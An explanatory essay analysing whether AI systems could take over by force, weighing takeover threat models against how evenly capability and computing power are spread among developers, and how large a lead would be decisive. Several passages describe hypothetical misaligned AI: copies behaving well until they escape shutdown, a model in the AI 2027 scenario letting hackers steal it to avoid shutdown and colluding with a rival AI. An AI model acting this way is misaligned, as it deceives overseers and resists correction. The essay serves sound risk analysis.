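# Could an AI take over by force? Competing developers and the prospects of resistance

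## What would a military takeover by AI involve, and why might it fail?

A military takeover by AI is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity through force or the credible threat of it. The possibility comes up in debates on AI safety because several companies are trying to build systems that match or exceed people at planning, research and engineering, and because nobody yet has a reliable way to check what goals such a system has acquired in training. The worry mostly concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. People disagree about whether future systems will be misaligned, and those who expect some to be still disagree about whether such a system could win a fight.

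Takeover by force differs from two related outcomes. An AI that released a deadly pathogen and then lost its data centres in the aftermath would have caused a catastrophe without taking over. People might also lose control of their future without a war, by handing one decision after another to machines.

### How much power would be enough

The debate's main term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It refers to a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) sets a stricter test, under which an agent has this advantage only if it can effectively counter every move its opponents could make. A system that would probably win a war would still fail this test, because a single move it did not counter could defeat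 it.

The advantage also depends on who the opponents are. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler has to be safe from later attacks as well as the present one.

A world is unipolar when one actor holds overwhelming power, and multipolar when several hold comparable power. Bostrom calls the single dominant actor a singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative blog essay, makes much the same distinction between one AI that controls everything and a rough equilibrium among several. Fragmentation is the spread of advanced AI across many companies and countries, none of which controls the others. A fragmented industry can still exist in a unipolar world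 if one developer is far enough ahead.

Several powerful AIs might be safer than one because there is a better chance that at least one of them is aligned with human interests. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay, supposes that each superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. If a great many exist, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be on humanity's side. With ten systems, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent, and with a hundred it is below 0.003 per cent. These figures are correct only if the systems succeed or fail independently. Developers who use similar methods and data may all get alignment wrong in the same way, and then a hundred systems would give little more protection than one.

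### Three possible attackers

Arguments about "the AI" taking over often slide between three different attackers, and what would stop one of them may do nothing against another.

The classic case is a takeover by a single misaligned AI, meaning one model, though the developer may run a very large number of copies of it at once. This case assumes that the copies share a goal and act together. That is plausible if the copies are identical, but less plausible if the developer has adjusted them separately for different jobs.

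In a coalition, AIs from different developers combine against people, although their goals may differ. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional example in which a misaligned American model, Agent-4, expects its developer to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and merges with the leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned. When AI development is split among several developers, a lone attacker faces rivals, but this no longer protects people if the rivals join the attack.

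In the last case the attackers are people, such as a government or a company's leaders, and their AI does what they tell it, so a coup needs no misalignment. Much of the relevant scholarship on war concerns human attackers. Weisiger (2025), for example, asks in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* what a state would gain from being first to have AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). His conclusions only partly apply to a rogue AI. A state begins a war with territory, factories and an army, which a rogue AI lacks at the outset. But a state also has cities and citizens that an enemy can threaten, and a rogue AI may have nothing comparable to lose.

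### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) gives one of the plainest arguments that AI could win a conflict with humanity. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses "defeat" literally, to mean that people are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He supposes that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity and leaves aside why they would.

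He first describes Bostrom's account of how an AI could win, in which it improves itself until it can hack systems worldwide, manipulate people, amass wealth and design cheap weapons that overpower armies. He then considers AIs that have no bodies and are only about as capable as people. He thinks they could still win because there would be so many of them.

The estimate is based on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky borrows his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparison with the brain. He supposes that such a system arrives around 2036, training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and one copy needs about 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which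 is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The copies could add to this starting number by earning money, renting more computers and finding ways to run more copies on each one. They could also pay or deceive people into acting for them, and operate robots and drones by remote control. Karnofsky thinks people's ability to switch off the servers would make things harder for the AIs but wouldn't save humanity, because the AIs could behave well until some of them had a place to run that was safe from shutdown. He compares them to a population that avoids hopeless uprisings against its government and waits until it can act together. He also compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another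 planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

The figure of several hundred million dates from 2022, and later developments have both raised and lowered the ratio of the computation used to train a model to the computation needed to run it. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. So whatever the model's size, the computation used to train it could generate about three times as many tokens as it learned from. Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a leading research model of 2022, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion. By this measure, the ratio rose roughly tenfold in two years. But since late 2024 the leading models have also reasoned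 at length before answering, which can multiply the computation needed for a single task.

The computation used to train Llama 3 could generate about 45 trillion tokens, enough to run about 140,000 copies for a year at ten tokens a second each. That is roughly the staff of a very large company. Karnofsky's figure describes a future training run far larger than any yet made, so this estimate does not refute it. But the starting population could differ from his by a factor of a thousand or more, depending on when human-level AI arrives and how much reasoning each task needs. If it is much smaller, his argument depends more on the growth that comes afterwards.

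### The people on each side

Among the sceptics, Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that competent opponents limit what superior intelligence and speed can gain in war. A better strategist can find the option with the best odds, but it could still fail.

titotal, a pseudonymous forum author and computational physicist, argues that AIs with incompatible goals would threaten one another as well as people, and that early systems would have exploitable flaws. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting and economics, doubts that any unified AI would outweigh rivals of comparable power. He also expects most AIs would do better by trading under a system of law than by going to war.

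In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responds to a well-known scenario in which the leading American company's misaligned AI exterminates humanity. He accepts the scenario's very fast technical progress for the sake of argument, then asks what would happen if the defenders had the new technologies too.

By contrast, Bostrom argues that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he adds that many of the things that keep people from exploiting such an advantage would not restrain an artificial system. Karnofsky emphasizes numbers and coordination. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on the AI 2027 scenario, replies to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He grants that careful preparation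 could foil any particular weapon, but fears that by then power would be too concentrated for anyone to prepare in time.

### Four premises, and how each could fail

The sceptics do not all make the same argument, but the part that concerns rival developers can be set out as four premises:

1. Capability is spread over many developers.
2. No one system therefore outweighs the rest.
3. The rest, both people and other AIs, would oppose an attacker.
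4. Their opposition would work.

An attempted takeover fails if all four are true. If one is false, the attacker has a chance of succeeding, though the other three may still be enough to stop it.

AI capability would become concentrated if one frontier developer (a company or state project whose best models are at or near the highest capability in the world) pulled far ahead of the others. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It could also happen through politics and business. Kokotajlo imagines a leading AI that helps arrange mergers, or drives rival companies out of the market with better products.

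Yet a monopoly on advanced AI might not be enough to overpower the rest of the world. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that human power comes mostly from societies that share and store what they learn, and much less from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project, for example, took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of his century. By this reasoning, a single system somewhat cleverer than a person could not defeat the world's armies and industries, even if it had no AI rivals. The argument is weaker if the system runs as hundreds of millions of coordinated copies, which together would be about the size of a society.

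The second premise can fail even while many developers remain close to the frontier. That would require a short lead in time to become a large gap in power, either because progress is very fast or because some technology gives its first owner control over the rest. Kokotajlo thinks that when progress is that fast, followers probably could not withstand a developer with a six-month lead. Takahashi argues that a small lead may matter less, because predicting what rivals will do can become exponentially harder. Extra computing power then brings only slowly growing returns, and a secure advantage would take orders of magnitude more of it. But he allows that an agent might gain a temporary edge by luck and make it permanent before the others caught up.

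Resistance might succeed even against an attacker that was stronger than everyone else. Weisiger notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Because superior strength does not guarantee success, the second and fourth premises have to be judged separately.

Resistance might not appear even in a world of evenly matched AIs, where it could have succeeded if anyone had organised it. The other AIs could join the attacker, which is the core of Karnofsky's reply to the idea of a balance of power, or they could stand aside. People could miss what was happening until it was too late. They could also arm the attacker themselves. In the AI 2027 scenario, the developer and the US government both trust the misaligned system, so it gains access to force without having to fight for it.

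The last premise depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack in some domain compared with preventing or surviving the attack. Even if there were many equally strong AIs, all but one of them loyal, and everyone was alert to the danger, people could still lose if the disloyal one could make a pathogen cheaply and spread it faster than the others could deploy filters, tests and treatments. Buterin disputes this, calling such an outcome "far from the slam-dunk" that AI 2027 describes. On cyberattack, Weisiger observes that even an AGI would have no reliable way into systems that are physically disconnected from any network. Even if defence failed, the attacker might not end up in charge, because the loyal AIs would still be there to fight it after most people were dead.

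## How evenly is advanced AI spread across companies and countries?

The leading AI companies are only weeks or months apart on test scores. Computing power is much less evenly spread, especially between countries. Neither comparison fully covers the models and features that developers keep private.

### Who has the best model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, publishes an index that combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score for each model. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each.

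That count makes the race look more open than it was. It rises whenever a new model outscores the last leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error or a company has only beaten its own earlier model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the lead passed between companies only nine times over the same period. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held it, and OpenAI held it for about four fifths of the time, including three spells of roughly six to seven months. The exact count depends on the edition of the index, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests. In the scores Epoch published in May 2026, Google also led for two weeks that February and March.

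OpenAI held the top score for long periods without being far ahead. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 156.2 and 155.0, respectively. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equalled about one month of progress.

The best scores at the start of August 2026 were as follows:

| Company | Country | Best model | Released | Score |
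|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash | July 2026 | 154.4 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 |
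| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 |

Two companies were about level at the top, with six others between four and nine points behind. The two best models in the lower group were Chinese. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first on a separate index by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Globaia, a group that makes data visualisations, later used Epoch's data to count 12 changes between companies and put the top score at 174.

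Epoch AI found that every model to top its index since 2023 had come from an American developer. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough computers can run them. Open-weight models matter to the argument about takeover because they let people use fairly advanced AI that they could never afford to train.

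Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To test this, they resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores each time, and treated the two models as level if the open-weight one scored higher in at least five per cent of the resamples.

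This is a generous test. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap between the two was eight points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The same set of scores can therefore support a lag of four to seven months, depending on the method of calculation.

Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap to about five points. When Moonshot released it in July, it outscored the model that had led until early March, which put it a little over four months behind on the stricter test. A lag measured on release day is always a low point, because it then grows daily until another strong open-weight model appears.

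The lag also depends on the task. In tests of 70 narrow cyber skills, the UK government's AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on an Epoch test about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's scores to calculate a lag of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

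Most of these figures may be too low. Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. But the private results may also be biased, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service can make a model look worse than it is.

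All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. In a conflict, the time the follower needed to reach the leader's present level would matter more. The two are equal if the follower improves as fast as the leader did over the same range, but a follower that improves more slowly will need longer.

### Who has the computers

Two developers with equally good models could still be very unequal in a fight, because one might have enough computing power to run ten times as many copies as the other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI processor since 2022) that would match a company's chips in peak speed. By this measure, Google's newer TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100s.

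Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates AI chip use by five American developers at the end of 2025. Companies seldom disclose these figures, so the estimates rely on electricity capacity, spending and outside analysts, and some have wide ranges.

| Developer | Computing power used (million H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
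| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

These central estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total in operation at about 16 million, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. On that assumption, the five developers had a little under 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI alone had about 11 per cent. If chips take six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half.

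On either assumption, no developer had nearly as much computing power as the rest combined. The other four in the table together had two and a half times as much as OpenAI. But most of the remaining chips were not running rival AIs that could have joined a defence. Many were used by smaller AI companies, or ran image generators, scientific models, or the systems that choose what people see on social media. Their owners could switch some of them to running advanced language models in an emergency, if they had a good model to load.

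Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google was the largest owner with about a quarter, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* attributes about three quarters of that to chips Google designed itself. The other four relied mainly on Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia earned about half of its data-centre revenue from its four or five largest customers. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making the leading chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

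OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The cloud companies that rent it to them could in principle cut off a developer whose AI turned hostile, a form of control that a ranking of developers leaves out. A developer's model may also run on a competitor's hardware. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which Epoch thinks may add roughly a quarter to each developer's figure. So a model can run on considerably more chips than its developer controls.

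OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI computing power is probably growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world total tripled, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster. In a simple illustration from Epoch, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the total and keep quadrupling while the world keeps tripling. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Epoch does not predict this, since such growth would soon require enormous increases in chip production and investment. But the illustration shows that the even spread of 2025 could disappear within a few years without a sudden breakthrough in AI.

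### The gap between the United States and China

All five developers in the table are American, as are the five largest owners of chips. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about ten to one. American export controls, which limit sales of the best chips to China, account for part of the difference.

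China's own production does not yet make up for this. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* puts Huawei's expected output for the year at 750,000 chips, which all of China's AI companies will have to share. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, expects the shortage to last at least three more years. According to the article, OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's total computing power for an automated research assistant alone.

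The estimates for China are less certain than those for American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and assigns chips to the owner's home country, wherever the data centre is. Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad. The true ratio could therefore be somewhat smaller than ten to one.

A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power can trail by only about seven months in capability because followers need less computing power to reach a given level. They can learn from published research and train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. More efficient models let a country run more copies, but with a tenth of the chips it can still run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. The usual comparison in months therefore makes China look much closer to the United States than it would be in a conflict between their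 AIs.

### What developers hold back

Public scores describe the models that outsiders can test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Astra can find previously unknown software flaws and write programs that exploit them. OpenAI first tested Astra without the public version's safeguards, and it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. The company's previous best cyber model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent.

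OpenAI limits Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. An outsider measuring Astra's ability to attack computer systems would therefore get a lower score than OpenAI did. Scores in other areas, such as mathematics, might be unaffected.

Anthropic made a similar division in June. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the public Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has added safeguards that pass some requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Anthropic said this affected fewer than five per cent of sessions, but Artificial Analysis saw it in about eight per cent of the tasks in its index, so part of Fable 5's score came from the older model. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI,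 points out that outsiders could not evaluate it.

Developers also have newer models that they have not released in any form. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says the leading companies are holding back stronger models for internal research. Outsiders mostly do not know how far ahead those models are.

Secrecy may hide little or none of the leader's advantage over its nearest rival, because the rival may also have an unreleased model. If the leader's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and the second company's is three months ahead of its own, the true gap between them is only one month wider than the public gap. A defender who depends on open-weight models has no unreleased model, so the public figures understate that defender's disadvantage by the full four months. The public figures are also least reliable for the skills that would matter most in an attack, because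 companies have the most reason to withhold those skills.

### What a downloaded model gives a defender

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot take it back or change it remotely. A government could run the model on offline machines, study how it works, and train it further to look for weaknesses in government systems. The government would still have the model if commercial AI services failed or came under an attacker's control. Owners of ordinary AI chips would also have a useful model to run on them.

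But the attacker can download the same model and look for ways to deceive or disable it before the conflict begins. The defender also still needs hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 13 of them. Those chips can work on many tasks at once, but doing much more work means buying or borrowing more. A ministry with a thousand H100s would have less than a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

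### Which measure matters most in a fight

The computing power that each side could keep running during the fight is the best single predictor of who would win a contest of force. A few months' lead in test scores matters less, because developers who are behind can copy much of what a better model can do, whereas a large data centre takes a long time to build. Computing power also determines how many copies of its AI each side can use for hacking, defence, planning and research.

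At the end of 2025, this measure favoured the sceptics' premise that no one system outweighs the rest, since even the largest developer used only about a ninth of the world's total. But seven other AI companies would provide little protection against a single model that came to run on most of the world's chips, including theirs. Most chips also belong to a handful of American companies, so a group that took control of those companies' data centres would face much weaker opposition than the number of developers suggests.

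Computing power would be a poor guide to how evenly advanced AI is spread if one developer had a hidden model so much better than the others that no number of copies of older models could make up for it. Public data cannot rule this out. The test scores make such a gap look unlikely among models released by September 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic scored almost the same.

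## How large a lead would one developer need?

A developer's lead helps it in a conflict only if it can use the lead before others catch up. How large a lead it needs therefore depends on how fast AI is improving and how long it takes to turn a better model into a means of overpowering rivals. The leading companies are currently weeks or months apart, a gap that could be harmless or decisive depending on these two factors.

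### Bostrom's case for a single winner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts from the speed of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff is short enough, the first project could complete its takeoff before the second begins. The first project would then hold a decisive strategic advantage for a while, and could make this advantage permanent by disabling its competitors. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, breaks the case for a single dominant AI into steps and objects to each.

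Bostrom expects an AI project to widen its lead partly because it would waste less effort as it grew. A company that hires more people gets more layers of management, slower communication and more employees who put their own interests first, but the parts of an AI system could all share one goal. Wu accepts this, but replies that nobody knows the takeoff will be fast, and that a slower one would give rivals time for breakthroughs. An AI only slightly less capable than the first superintelligence might be able to resist it, and the leader could not disable a project it did not know about.

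Bostrom argues that secrecy also helps the leader, because the parts of a unified AI would have no reason to leak or defect as employees do. Even a rival that watched the leader closely would need time to switch to the better method, which might require new equipment and a new design. Wu answers that rivals can make progress without copying anyone. The leader may also hit a bottleneck while the others close the gap.

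Wu also addresses an argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that one breakthrough could produce a single winner, much as ships and guns let Europeans defeat peoples who had neither. Wu objects that a discovery takes time to become a weapon. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States did not test an atomic bomb until July 1945. Rivals who know the same science can use that time, and they only have to build something that counters the leader, which Wu expects to be quicker than building the means to dominate everyone.

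Finally, Wu doubts that every superintelligence would try to take over. One with many different goals might find that another plan served those goals better.

Most of these objections show that a single winner is not inevitable, but they don't show that one is unlikely. The atomic bomb is also an awkward example for Wu, who points out that having it first did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. The American monopoly lasted four years, and American leaders had moral and political reasons not to exploit it by force. Bostrom thinks an AI might lack that kind of restraint. The seven years from the discovery of fission to the bomb also reflect how fast people could do the work.

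### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Sotala (2016) argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI could gain a decisive advantage gradually. A "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes superhuman so quickly that people can no longer control it, would produce one very quickly, but Sotala rejects the common assumption that Bostrom's argument depends on a hard takeoff.

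Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose two developers start level, and one doubles its capability every four months while the other takes five. After two years the faster one is 2.3 times as capable. After five years it is eight times as capable, although neither has made a sudden jump. The slower developer would have had years to notice and respond, which is the main difference from a hard takeoff.

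In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) defended the same conclusion by analogy with historical cases. While working on an improved version, he decided that the original argument contained a big mistake, and he added a note to say so. The conclusion may still be right, but his historical analogy is poor evidence for it.

### What a lag costs under different kinds of growth

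In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Buterin said that the ratios between AIs stay the same if they all improve exponentially, but that a developer with a slight lead pulls further ahead if growth is faster than exponential. His worst case is a single leap, such as an algorithm or a new technology that multiplies the leader's power at once.

If capability grows exponentially, doubling every four months, a follower *L* months behind has the capability the leader had *L* months ago. The leader is therefore 2^(*L*/4) times as capable at any given time.

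In one model of faster-than-exponential growth, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time remaining before some limit date. Each doubling then takes half the remaining time. With 12 months left, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If a follower repeats the leader's path *L* months later, the leader is 1 + *L*/*r* times as capable as the follower, where *r* is the number of months the leader has left before the limit date.

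| Growth | Lag | Time left before the limit date | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 1 month | No limit date | 1.2 |
| Doubling every four months | 4 months | No limit date | 2 |
| Doubling every four months | 6 months | No limit date | 2.8 |
| Accelerating | 3 months | 12 months | 1.25 |
| Accelerating | 3 months | 3 months | 2 |
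| Accelerating | 3 months | 1 month | 4 |
| Accelerating | 3 months | 1 week | 13 |

The last figure counts a month as four weeks. In the accelerating case, the follower never falls further behind in months, but its position gets much worse. The ratio stays low for most of the period, and nearly all of the change comes in the final weeks. A real developer would run short of chips, electricity or ideas before its capability became infinite, so the formula must stop holding before the limit date. The ratio would reach 13 only if the formula held until very late.

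Growth could also be slower than exponential. If capability rises in a straight line from zero, a developer with a three-month lead is 1.33 times as capable as its rival after one year and only 1.05 times as capable after five, so a lead of fixed length matters less every year.

In Buterin's worst case, the result depends on how the leader uses its leap. Suppose the leap multiplies capability by 100 and the follower makes the same discovery a month later. The leader has an enormous advantage for that month and then loses nearly all of it. Buterin fears that the leader would use the month to find all the other improvements before anyone else could.

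*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first to build a sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power. On this view, once AI automates AI research, progress compounds exponentially and any gap can only grow. But if developers grow exponentially at the same rate, only the absolute gap between them grows. If one has a capability of 100 and another has 50, three doublings take them to 800 and 400, and the leader is still twice as capable. The doctrine therefore requires either faster-than-exponential growth or a leader that improves at a faster rate than its rivals.

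Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, from a pitch deck, that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. By August 2026 several companies were still within months of the leaders on public tests, but the prediction also covers later models, so it could still come true.

None of these ratios measures military power, so an AI that scores twice as high on some measure is not equivalent to an army twice the size. If capability means the amount of research a developer gets from each chip, a follower could make up for a six-month lag under steady growth by having 2.8 times as many chips, which is about the ratio between OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Even a leader with a ratio of 13 in software research would have to turn that advantage into weapons, break-ins or influence over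 people before it could defeat an army. But a ratio of 1.2 could be enough if it let the leader find a flaw in a rival's computers that the rival had missed.

### Are six months too many?

In the 2025 discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo said he feared a six-month lead because a more powerful AI could find a strategy that the defenders had not considered, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the period of fastest progress.

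Even then, at least one of those companies would need an aligned AI, and Kokotajlo thought this unlikely. Making a system safe takes extra time and money, which people in the field call an "alignment tax". He expected this tax to set a careful company back by more than three months. A company that began three months behind would then be more than six months behind, a gap he considers too large.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who built an early formal model of AI takeoff, replied that a delay of six months seemed fine. He pointed out that building large-scale physical infrastructure takes several years, and so would a takeover that depended on it. He added that Buterin's view was a reason to be happier with a world where only one company solves alignment, and to oppose merging all AI development into one project.

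The two disagree mainly about how long an attack takes to prepare. Suppose the leader needs *A* months to turn a new capability into a successful attack, and a follower needs *D* months to prepare a defence once it has the same capability. If the follower is *L* months behind, its defence is ready after *L* + *D* months. The attack comes first if *L* is greater than *A* − *D*.

If the attack needs two years of factory building and the defence takes one year, the leader needs a lead of more than 12 months, so Davidson is right that six months is not enough. If the attack needs three months of hacking and the defence still takes a year, the attacker wins with no lead at all. Keeping developers close in capability then gives no protection unless the defenders start work before they can match the attacker. The sabotage Kokotajlo describes lengthens the defence time, *D*, and so reduces the lead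 the attacker needs.

This calculation treats attack and defence as separate projects with fixed lengths. AI could shorten both, and the leader would have the better AI. But some delays, such as waiting for concrete to set or machines to be shipped, have little to do with intelligence, so AI would probably shorten construction less than software development.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

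The case for a short and decisive race depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, a term people use for several different claims. Two economists writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do, found that some people apply it to any feedback from better models to better research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people.

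AI's help with research is weak evidence of a runaway process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes such help from a reliable process that continues largely without human direction. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires that a system help produce a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources, and that these gains continue from one system to the next. The paper also notes that progress can speed up even while each step gets harder, if enough extra researchers and shared knowledge make up for the difficulty.

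*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether progress would keep accelerating if a developer added no more staff or chips. It measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes new improvements arrive less than 1 per cent faster, the growth rate gradually falls towards zero. If they arrive exactly 1 per cent faster, growth stays exponential, and above that it accelerates. The accelerating curve in the table above assumes a strong effect, with a 1 per cent rise in capability making improvement 2 per cent faster. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that the equivalent figure is well below 1 per cent.

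AI adds a new loop, because better algorithms produce better models and better models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength from three quantities:

- **The return on research.** Algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. So they assume that a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
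- **The effect of efficiency on models.** A rise of roughly 15 per cent in efficiency adds one point to a model's score on Epoch's index.
- **The effect of models on research.** This is the quantity they know least about.

Together, the first two set a threshold for the third. If a one-point improvement in AI makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, the extra research is enough to produce the next point, and the process can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so each point produces about six tenths of the next. They also see evidence that the figure is rising.

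The 15 per cent threshold is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the present 9 per cent is already above it. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is above 15 per cent.

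The 9 per cent is uncertain too, since it relies on what companies and workers report. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for its staff using Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think such figures are hard to interpret but clearly rising. In their note for METR, the two economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

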